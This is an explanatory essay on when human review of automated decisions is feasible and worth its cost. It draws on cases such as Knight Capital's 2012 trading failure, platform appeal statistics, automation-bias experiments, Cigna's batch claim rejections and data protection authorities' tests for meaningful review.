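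**Emergency braking.** Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. On a dry road the car might slow by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs about 12 metres to stop. Braking must therefore start within the first 8 metres, which the car covers in just under 0.6 seconds. A surprised driver usually needs more than a second to start braking. Someone who first had to review the software's decision to brake would need even longer.

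Automatic emergency braking reverses the usual roles, because the machine steps in when the person has not acted. Under NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, the US road safety regulator's rule for cars and light trucks, the system brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force to the driver's own braking. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, also defines a collision warning as a sound and a visual signal meant to make the driver react at once. The warning helps if the driver has time to act; otherwise the car brakes by itself.

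Automated insulin systems read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose every few minutes. At one adjustment every five minutes, a patient who had to approve each one would answer 288 requests a day, about 96 of them during eight hours of sleep. Five minutes is enough time to approve a dose, but the requests would come so often that a patient who had to answer them all would lose most of the benefit of the device.

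Live supervision is more realistic. Rapid-acting insulin typically takes about 15 minutes to start working and then acts for several hours, so a patient who is awake and notices an excessive dose often has time to respond. A finger-prick test can show whether the sensor is wrong, which the system may be unable to detect from its own data. The patient cannot remove the insulin but can counter it by eating sugar. At night, *N* depends almost entirely on whether an alarm wakes someone. Switching the pump off is only a partial remedy, because a patient who goes without insulin for hours can become seriously ill.

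The marketplace from the earlier example has much more time to decide whether to suspend an account. Suppose a flagged account waits two hours for a reviewer, who spends 20 minutes reading the file and one minute recording a decision. Doubling the total as a margin gives 4 hours and 42 minutes. If the platform can hold the seller's payouts for 24 hours while the listings stay up, the inequality holds with more than 19 hours to spare. The reviewer can also see all the data the system used and ask the seller for more.

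A platform has good reason to suspend an account first and review the decision straight afterwards if buyers are losing money by the minute, for instance because a criminal has taken over an honest seller's account and is sending buyers fraudulent payment links. A quick review still matters because an honest seller loses trade every day while the account is suspended. The EU's platform work directive allows two weeks to answer a worker's request for review, which would be a long time to go without income.

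### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of its systems bought and sold shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. The US securities regulator, the SEC, gives a detailed account in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

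The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when it had filled an order, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

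The first warnings were e-mails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. They mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and Knight staff received 97 of them before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Staff may have had enough time to find the missing code, but nobody started looking for it.

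When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counter, the server kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw at the opening that a large volume of positions was building up in one account. They could not quickly tell why, because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, raised no automatic alarms, and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made things worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

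By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The account's limit was $2 million. At a steady rate, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second. No person could have enforced that limit, and Knight had not connected it to any system that blocked orders automatically. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

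People were present throughout and knew early on that something was wrong, but they could not diagnose the fault in time. Part of the trouble was that they tried to diagnose it before stopping the router. Finding the missing code took a long time, but they could have cut the connection to the market as soon as they decided that the positions were abnormal and unexplained. If someone had done that after five minutes, Knight would have ended up with roughly a ninth of the position, again assuming a steady rate. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

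The best opportunity for human intervention came before trading began. According to the SEC, a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. A second technician would have had far longer to compare eight servers than anyone had to judge an order after 9:30. It would also have been easy to require prior approval for the one software change, whereas no one could have approved each of the millions of orders it produced.

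### How far the claim of infeasibility holds

Bill Franks, who writes about data analytics, makes the operators' case in Kennesaw State University's *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (2021). He accepts that people can approve cancer diagnoses and insurance payouts, but argues that nobody could approve a self-driving car's every decision to accelerate, brake or turn. He recommends that people instead monitor the overall process and have a kill switch ready.

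Franks is right about prior approval in such cases, and also about advertising bids and bank staff checking instant payments. The alternative needs more than a monitor and a switch. Knight had people watching, and they still let the router run for 45 minutes. Monitoring works only if *N* + *U* + *A* is short enough, which usually requires someone to decide in advance what reading justifies a stop.

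The article also does not distinguish the number of decisions from how quickly each must be made. A platform that suspends a million accounts a year may need many reviewers, but each case can wait until a reviewer is free.

Speed is a much weaker objection to review on request. A reviewer can spend a week on a decision that took the software ten milliseconds, and the software does not have to slow down. The speed of the original decision therefore does not justify refusing a review that Article 22 requires. Review on request is of limited use, however, when the action cannot be reversed, such as when a fraudster has already withdrawn someone's money.

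Even when a person has too little time to intervene, someone may have chosen the deadline. Banks used to check the payer and recipient of each transfer against lists of people under EU sanctions. This flagged a very large number of transfers, most of which involved nobody on the lists. The EU acknowledges in the preamble to its regulation that banks rejected flagged instant payments because they could not verify them within the time limit. Banks must now check their customers against the lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change, and may not repeat this check during an instant transfer, so staff no longer have to resolve a possible match while a payment waits.

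The ten-second limit comes from an EU regulation. Before instant payments, banks generally bundled transfers and submitted them at set times, which left time for a person to check a doubtful one. EU legislators wanted faster payments and accepted less time for checks in return. The regulation also lets a payer and a bank agree on a later time for a transfer, and the ten seconds then start at that time. A slower payment is therefore possible, although many customers would not want one.

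An operator cannot always change the deadline on its own. A bank has to obey the ten-second rule unless legislators allow more time, and an advertiser that takes two seconds to bid will lose every auction unless Google does. Franks gives the harder example of a country under attack by a swarm of armed drones. The attacker sets the pace, so the defence would fail if soldiers had to approve every shot.

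A marketplace that suspends sellers within a second of a high fraud score has usually chosen that speed. It could keep instant suspension for accounts that are costing buyers money by the minute, and hold the other cases until a person has reviewed them.

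## Estimating what human review costs

A marketplace that has time to hold a suspension for a reviewer may still object that it cannot afford the reviewers. Testing that objection takes five numbers: how many decisions the system makes, what share of them are adverse (they refuse, remove or reduce something for the affected person), what share of the adverse decisions people contest, how many minutes a reviewer spends on a case, and what an hour of review costs. Multiplied together, they give the monthly bill:

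cost = decisions × share adverse × share contested × (minutes per case ÷ 60) × hourly cost

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a platform makes 10 million decisions a month about payments, listings and accounts. If 0.5 percent of them (50,000) are adverse and people contest 10 percent of those, the platform has 5,000 cases to review each month. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 1,667 hours. At 40 euros an hour, they cost about 67,000 euros, or 13.33 euros a case. A reviewer with 120 hours a month for cases can handle 360, so the platform needs 14 reviewers.

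| Decisions reviewed | Cases a month | Hours | Reviewers | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested adverse decisions | 5,000 | 1,667 | 14 | 67,000 euros |
| All adverse decisions | 50,000 | 16,667 | 139 | 667,000 euros |
| Every decision | 10 million | 3.3 million | about 27,800 | 133 million euros |

The objection in Brazil's veto message applies to the bottom row, but review on request, shown in the top row, adds only two-thirds of a cent to the cost of each decision the platform makes.

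The 20 minutes must be an average that includes the slow cases. If nine cases in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 110, the average is 20, and an operator who budgets 10 minutes per case will hire half the reviewers it needs. Requests that aren't appeals pull the average down. In *Appeals by Reporters*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, 144 of 153 appeals from people who had reported content did not contest any earlier decision. The hourly cost must also include paid time not spent on review. If the platform pays a reviewer for 160 hours a month and gets 120 hours of review, staff costs of 30 euros per paid hour become 40 euros per hour of review.

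Independent review costs much more than 13.33 euros a case. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online platforms, users can take a dispute to a certified outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, planned in 2024 to charge platforms 95 euros a case and users 5 euros, according to ABC News' *Facebook, YouTube and TikTok users in Europe get forum to challenge social*. It has since dropped the users' fee, according to its *New EU Digital Right*. Platforms typically pay the fee whether they win or lose, and it must not exceed the body's actual costs, according to the law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025). An in-house reviewer can skip two of the outside body's steps, checking whether it can take the case and getting the file from the platform. Still, 5,000 cases a month at 95 euros each would cost 475,000 euros, so an operator should time its own reviewers before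 relying on a figure as low as 13.33 euros.

### How many people contest a decision

The share of decisions contested is the hardest of the five numbers to guess in advance. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives EU figures for January to June 2025, but its percentages are approximate because some complaints concern decisions from an earlier period. For comparison, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans through which many older Americans receive public health insurance. These insurers require approval before they pay for some treatments, and both staff and software take part in the decisions.

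| Adverse decision | Number | Contested | Reversed, as a share of those contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook account closed, all reasons | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% |
| Facebook account closed for fraud or deception | 320,000 | 37% | 36% |
| Facebook post or other ordinary content removed | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% |
| Facebook Marketplace listing removed | 10.1 million | 1.4% | 8% |
| Medicare Advantage treatment request refused | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 81% |

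The example's 10 percent appeal rate is close to the rates for removed posts and refused treatments, but it would be far too low for fraud suspensions. Most of the accounts Facebook closed fell under "account integrity", and many of those were probably fake accounts whose makers had no grounds to appeal. Someone who loses a real account over alleged fraud has more reason to object. At a 37 percent appeal rate, the invented platform would have 18,500 cases a month and need 52 reviewers, costing about 247,000 euros.

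The share of adverse decisions matters just as much. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.7 percent of requests in full or in part. With that refusal rate and an 11.5 percent appeal rate, 10 million decisions would produce about 88,600 contested cases. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would cost 1.2 million euros, and medical files would probably take longer.

A low appeal rate keeps review costs down, but the rate may rise if appealing becomes easier. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists cost, time and ignorance of one's rights among the reasons people do not go to court over automated decisions. It also cites a survey of 519 social media users in which many of the 230 who had appealed ran into difficulties, often because the platform gave no instructions. An operator that fixes these problems should expect more appeals. Appeal rates can also rise over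 time. KFF found that the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that patients or their doctors appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, which would increase a review budget by about half.

### Queues, delay and rebuilding

Fourteen reviewers provide 1,680 hours a month, only 13 more than the example requires. This leaves almost no room for an uneven workload. Reviewers who run out of files on a quiet morning cannot save the idle hours for a busy afternoon. If one reviewer is ill for a month, the backlog grows by 320 cases. Even the full team has time for only about 40 extra cases a month, so it would need about two years to clear 1,000 extra appeals caused by a faulty software update.

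Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a single reviewer. If cases arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short cases and a few long ones), the average wait before the reviewer opens a file is

wait = *t* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *t* is the average time per case and *u* is the share of working time the reviewer spends on cases. With 20-minute cases, the wait is 80 minutes when *u* is 80 percent, more than six hours at 95 percent and 33 working hours at 99 percent. At 100 percent the queue grows without limit. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits than a single reviewer who is equally busy, but it too must stay below 100 percent. Seventeen reviewers would be busy 82 percent of the time and could clear those 1,000 extra appeals in under a month. They would cost about 82,000 euros a month instead of 67,000.

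Delay also costs money, often for someone other than the system's operator. When review happens on request, the affected person usually goes without the account or treatment until the review is over. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint from an account owner or the person who posted the content, for Facebook and Instagram combined. Independent review is slower. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an average of 65 days for the year to March 2026.

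Prior approval shifts the cost of delay to the people a correct decision would protect. Suppose 47,500 of the example's 50,000 adverse decisions are correct fraud suspensions, and each waits three hours for approval while the fraudster takes 2 euros an hour from buyers. Unless the platform holds the sellers' payouts, the delay costs buyers 285,000 euros a month, more than two-fifths of what the reviewers cost.

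An operator may also have to rebuild its software. A pipeline that runs straight from score to suspension may have no way to keep a case pending, no screen that shows a reviewer the evidence, and no command that reverses everything the suspension set off. If adding these costs 600,000 euros and the result lasts three years, the platform in the example pays about 16,700 euros a month, or 3.33 euros per contested case. A company with 50 contested cases a month would pay 333 euros per case, so small firms have a stronger objection to this expense than large ones. But at that volume, an employee with access to the records could probably correct the wrong decisions by hand.

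### The break-even rule

Knowing what a review costs does not settle whether it is worth the money. It is worth it if

*p* · *d* · *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *d* is the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and *H* is the harm in euros that the correction prevents. (In the previous section's inequality, *H* was a length of time.) On the other side, *c* is the cost of the review, *f* is the chance that the reviewer mistakenly reverses a sound decision, and *R* is the cost of that mistake, for instance when a fraudster gets an account back.

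Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions and reverses 1 percent of the right ones. Each correction prevents 600 euros of harm, each mistaken reversal costs 200 euros, and each review costs 13.33 euros. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 = 15 euros and the expected cost is 13.33 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 200 = 15.23 euros, so review costs 23 cents more than it saves. If 20 percent are wrong, the benefit rises to 60 euros and the cost falls to 14.93 euros. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 5.1 percent.

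Both error rates can occur on the same platform, because people who have been wronged are more likely to object. Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 adverse decisions (5 percent) are wrong, and 1,000 of those errors are among the 5,000 contested cases, for an error rate of 20 percent. Reviewing only the contested cases then brings a net benefit of about 225,000 euros a month. Reviewing all 50,000 brings a net loss of about 12,000 euros, because only 3.3 percent of the 45,000 uncontested cases are wrong and reviewing them loses 237,000 euros. An operator with money left over after reviewing the contested cases should therefore look for uncontested ones that are unusually likely to be wrong, such as those that scored just above the cut-off.

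A narrow failure shouldn't count for much, since at 5 percent an extra 10 euros of averted harm would reverse the result. *H* could easily be 10 euros too low if it covers only the person who appealed. A review may also expose a faulty rule or a bad data source, and correcting that protects everyone the same fault would have affected.

*H* also shrinks while a case waits. If a wrongly suspended seller loses 30 euros a day and would otherwise stay suspended for 20 days, correcting the error immediately averts a loss of 600 euros, but correcting it on the tenth day averts only 300. Even at an error rate of 20 percent, a review that comes after about 15 days costs more than it saves. An operator could make its reviews look worthless by being slow, so a fair calculation uses the harm that a prompt review would avert.

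### Using reversal rates

Operators rarely know *p* or *d*, but they can count how often their reviewers reverse a decision. The reversal rate *v* consists of corrected errors and mistaken reversals:

*v* = *p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Therefore, *p* · *d* is at least *v* − *f*, and an operator can apply the break-even rule without estimating *p* and *d* separately. About 23 percent of the people who contested the closure of a Facebook account got it back. If 1 percent of sound closures are reversed by mistake and the other costs are as in the example, review is worth its cost when a correction prevents more than about 71 euros of harm.

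The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users had contested through the platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA took effect. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated from very large platforms' own reports that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. That figure excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. The rate was 46.2 percent at TikTok and 9.6 percent at YouTube. At YouTube's rate, and with the example's costs, a correction would have to avert about 178 euros of harm to justify the cost of review. YouTube also suspended about 1.5 million users for filing manifestly unfounded complaints, which suggests that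 it receives many such complaints or that it readily classifies complaints as unfounded.

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest US health insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43 percent in the marketplace plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. The patient gains either way, but if missing documents cause most of the refusals, a clearer request form would be cheaper than a review. The rates may also differ partly because failed appeals in Medicare Advantage automatically go to an independent reviewer. A US government watchdog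 has suggested that this leads insurers to examine their own refusals more carefully.

The reversal rate for contested cases also overstates the error rate among all adverse decisions, because contested decisions are more likely to be wrong, which is why they are worth reviewing first. Meta reports a broader measure, the "automation overturn rate", which is the share of everything its software acted on that it later restored. The rate was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram combined, close to the example's break-even point. But for ordinary Facebook content it ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, so the same review could fall short of breaking even in one language and easily do so in another. Meta warns that some restored content did break its rules and that some errors are never corrected.

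Figures from independent bodies need more caution. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could see the content, but in only 35 percent of its account suspension cases, which numbered fewer than 150. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that another body, User Rights, found 84.4 percent of platform decisions unjustified. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. In cases where User Rights needed to see restricted content, it based 66 percent of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those went to the user by default. The 84.4 percent figure therefore partly reflects how often platforms failed to provide the information.

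With the 35 percent rate and a fee of 95 euros, independent review of a suspension would be worthwhile if a correction averted more than about 285 euros of harm. Someone who earns a living through an account could lose that much in a few days. This assumes the platform complies, but the outside bodies' decisions are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90 percent of cases at TikTok but only around 13 percent at Meta.

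### Who pays when nobody reviews

Without review, the 2,500 wrong decisions in the example cost the people affected 1.5 million euros a month, while the platform saves 67,000 euros. Reviewing the contested cases would correct 500 of the errors and prevent 300,000 euros of that harm.

The platform may still have no financial reason to carry out a review. If it earns a 10 percent commission, a seller's 600 euros of lost sales costs it 60 euros. At an error rate of 20 percent, the expected benefit of a review to the platform is 6 euros, less than the 13.33 euros it would spend on the review. The ICO calls this a negative externality, a cost that a business causes and other people bear. It argues that individuals often suffer delays, stress and unfair outcomes when automated decisions go wrong, while the organisations that use the systems do not.

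This gap between the platform's costs and everyone's costs is a good reason for the law to require review instead of leaving the choice to operators. An operator can use the break-even rule to decide where to provide more review than the law requires, but not to justify providing less, because Article 22 of the GDPR makes no exception for expense.

Suspended Facebook and Instagram users have borne such costs. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports that Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account ban cases before Appeals Centre Europe. When Meta does not supply it, the centre decides for the user by default, but Meta is not obliged to restore the account. More than 500 people complained to the BBC last year about bans on the two services, saying they could not appeal or reach a person.

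The cost of wrongful refusals is harder to estimate when patients do not appeal. About 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals went unappealed in 2024. If even one in ten of those refusals would have been overturned on appeal, insurers avoided paying for about 360,000 requests, and patients either went without the treatment or found another way to get it.

### Cheaper review with AI

Some large platforms are cutting human moderators as they automate more moderation. Social Media Today reports that TikTok disclosed 3,738 EU moderators in August 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and that software made 94.1 percent of its removals without human review. Meta cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900, according to an e-commerce newsletter writer (Drecksler, 2026). These cuts may mean that each review has become cheaper or that people review fewer cases.

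AI could make a review cheaper by collecting the evidence, translating it and drafting a summary. If this cut the reviewer's time from 20 minutes to 8 and cost 20 cents a case, a review would cost 5.53 euros instead of 13.33, and the break-even error rate would fall from 5.1 to 2.5 percent. On the example's figures, reviewing all 50,000 adverse decisions, including the uncontested ones, would become worthwhile, at about 277,000 euros a month. Reviewing all 10 million decisions would still cost about 55 million euros.

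The same tools also make it easier to write an appeal. If the share of decisions contested rose from 10 to 24 percent, the platform would spend as much on reviewing contested cases as it did before. It would correct more wrong decisions for the same money, provided that the additional appeals were not much weaker than the earlier ones.

A greater danger is that reviewers who work from a summary overlook what it leaves out. For contested cases with a 20 percent error rate, the AI saves 7.80 euros a case. That saving disappears if the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct falls from 50 to 43 percent. If the share falls to 20 percent, the net benefit of a review drops from 45 euros to 17, even though the review costs less than half as much.

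## What a human reviewer adds

The previous section's calculations assumed that a reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions. In experiments, people often do worse because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations. Reviewers do better when they have evidence the software lacked and are free to act on it. Some lawyers and philosophers argue that people should have a right to a human decision even if reviewers make more mistakes than the software.

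### Experiments on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

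Green finds that people are generally bad at telling which of a system's recommendations to override. Some reviewers defer too much. London police who judged matches from a live facial recognition system believed them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, however, often depart from the risk scores they receive before a trial, mostly to detain people whose scores favored release. Many are also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

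A 2023 experiment in the journal Radiology, cited by the EDPS, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. At these rates, a marketplace's reviewers would correct between a fifth and just under half of the wrong suspensions. The comparison is loose, because the radiologists saw the suggestion beside the image and had nobody to ask for more information.

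Explaining the machine's reasons does not necessarily help. In a 2021 experiment, also cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients and were significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation. Green cites other studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some worked without AI advice, and others received recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one without that correction. According to the EDPS, the researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. The reviewers therefore did not filter out the bias. Even a careful reviewer would struggle to do so, because discrimination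 is usually a pattern across many decisions, and a single rejected applicant may look like any other.

People can prefer a system they are able to correct even when this makes its decisions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, ran an online experiment in which 292 people chose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm more often, by 7 percentage points, if they could adjust its predictions. But they were less likely to intervene on the least accurate predictions, and the option to adjust made decisions less accurate overall.

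This supports Green's second criticism, that oversight policies give governments a false sense of security about poor algorithms. Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

### When reviewers catch errors

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Software scores how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a fault made the software display wrong scores for some families. Researchers later found that staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. Green acknowledges that they overrode many of the errors. The staff also had the caller's account, so they could notice when a score did not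 fit.

Green notes that people use an algorithm better if they must make a preliminary judgment before seeing its suggestion. An operator can arrange this cheaply by hiding the score until the reviewer has read the file, although each case may then take longer.

Green's argument is mainly about a person who judges a case when the algorithm produces its output, which resembles prior approval. Review on request differs because the affected person has objected and can supply missing facts. Green criticises this kind of review too, because it burdens people who have already suffered harm, it can be slow, and reviewers may still override the software in the wrong cases. The burden and the delay are real. The criticism of reviewers' judgment is weaker where a seller sends in delivery receipts that the software did not have, but it still applies, since judges can hear from defendants and use their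 discretion badly anyway. One likely reason is that a judge may face public blame for releasing someone who commits a crime, while nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have been harmless.

In American health insurance, the outcome of a case can depend heavily on the stage at which people review it. Software from naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs by comparing the patient with about six million others. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the estimate, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Yet when patients appealed against refusals of nursing-home care that naviHealth had processed, their insurers reversed 97 percent of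 those refusals.

The people at both stages worked within the insurance system, and those who handled the appeals changed 97 percent of the refusals they saw. They probably had more documents and more freedom. The 97 percent shows that a person can reach a very different result from the software when the circumstances allow it, but it is not an error rate for all of naviHealth's refusals, because patients choose which ones to appeal.

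### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The system, PxDx, picked out claims for treatments that did not match preset criteria, and doctors then rejected them in batches.

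The reporters relied on internal documents and former Cigna employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused about 60,000 in a single month. Cigna also refused to pay $350 for a blood test that a doctor had ordered to find the cause of a patient's bone pain. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, which can lead to osteoporosis if untreated.

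Reviewing 300,000 refusals takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 100,000 hours at 20 minutes each, the figure in the previous section's example. A doctor cannot determine in 1.2 seconds whether a patient needed a test, particularly without opening the file. In the break-even rule, such a reviewer's chance of correcting a wrong decision is close to zero, so the review has almost no value to the patient, even though it takes so little time.

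Cigna disputes the account. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the company called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits that followed misunderstood how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. In its formal answer to one lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That may be fair for a simple matching tool, but it does not settle whether a doctor considered each claim.

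Patients filed that lawsuit in a federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director but that the directors took no part in reviewing claims. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that Cigna sends a separate letter with every PxDx refusal and had sent none about these three patients' claims. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, and could hardly have had any, because only the insurer knows how it processed a claim.

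The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, but Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he let them amend those claims. The remaining plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that he allowed these arguments because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

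By August 2026 only two plaintiffs were still named in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), in which both sides asked for more time. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. The court has not yet ruled on that request or on whether the reviews were lawful.

The American case depends largely on what Cigna promised its members. Under the GDPR, a patient would not need such a promise. If the reported facts are right, European regulators would probably treat the refusals as solely automated despite the doctors' signatures.

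### Tests for a meaningful review

Regulators have tried to turn the word "meaningful" into questions that an operator can answer. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), and *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, largely overlap. Between them, they include questions about a reviewer's authority, competence, time, information and independence. The Dutch document was a consultation draft, and the authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

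**Authority** means that the reviewer can change the outcome. As an example of someone without it, the AEPD describes a prison officer who must carry out a judge's parole decision but cannot change that decision or the prediction of reoffending behind it. Formal authority is not always enough. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were entitled to change the software's result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. An auditor should ask how often reviewers have changed a decision and what happened to them afterwards.

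A competent reviewer needs to know the subject and the software's weaknesses. The AEPD says that a health professional in the relevant specialty should check an automated diagnosis. The mammogram experiment supports this, since the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. But even they misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, so expertise is only a partial remedy.

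Time is the easiest of these to check, because most systems record when a reviewer opens and closes a case. The AEPD imagines an employee who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. In an eight-hour day, that employee would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute. An operator can do the same calculation for its own staff, using the time they have left after their other duties.

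A reviewer should consider more information than the software used. The Dutch authority describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. A reviewer might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A misplaced comma can also make an ordinary sum look like fraud, but a person would recognise the typing error. The authority wants reviewers to be able to add facts, correct the data and contact the person concerned if necessary. It also warns that people may find requests for more information intrusive, so a reviewer shouldn't ask for everything that might be relevant.

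**Independence** means the employer does not push the reviewer towards a result. In the Dutch guide's example, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Production targets can have the same effect. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that management rewarded volume over accuracy and many notices went out without a proper review. Even without orders or targets, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

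Many employers do not meet these standards. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) summarises what the ICO learned from more than 30 British employers about their recruitment software. These employers often relied on the software alone, without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

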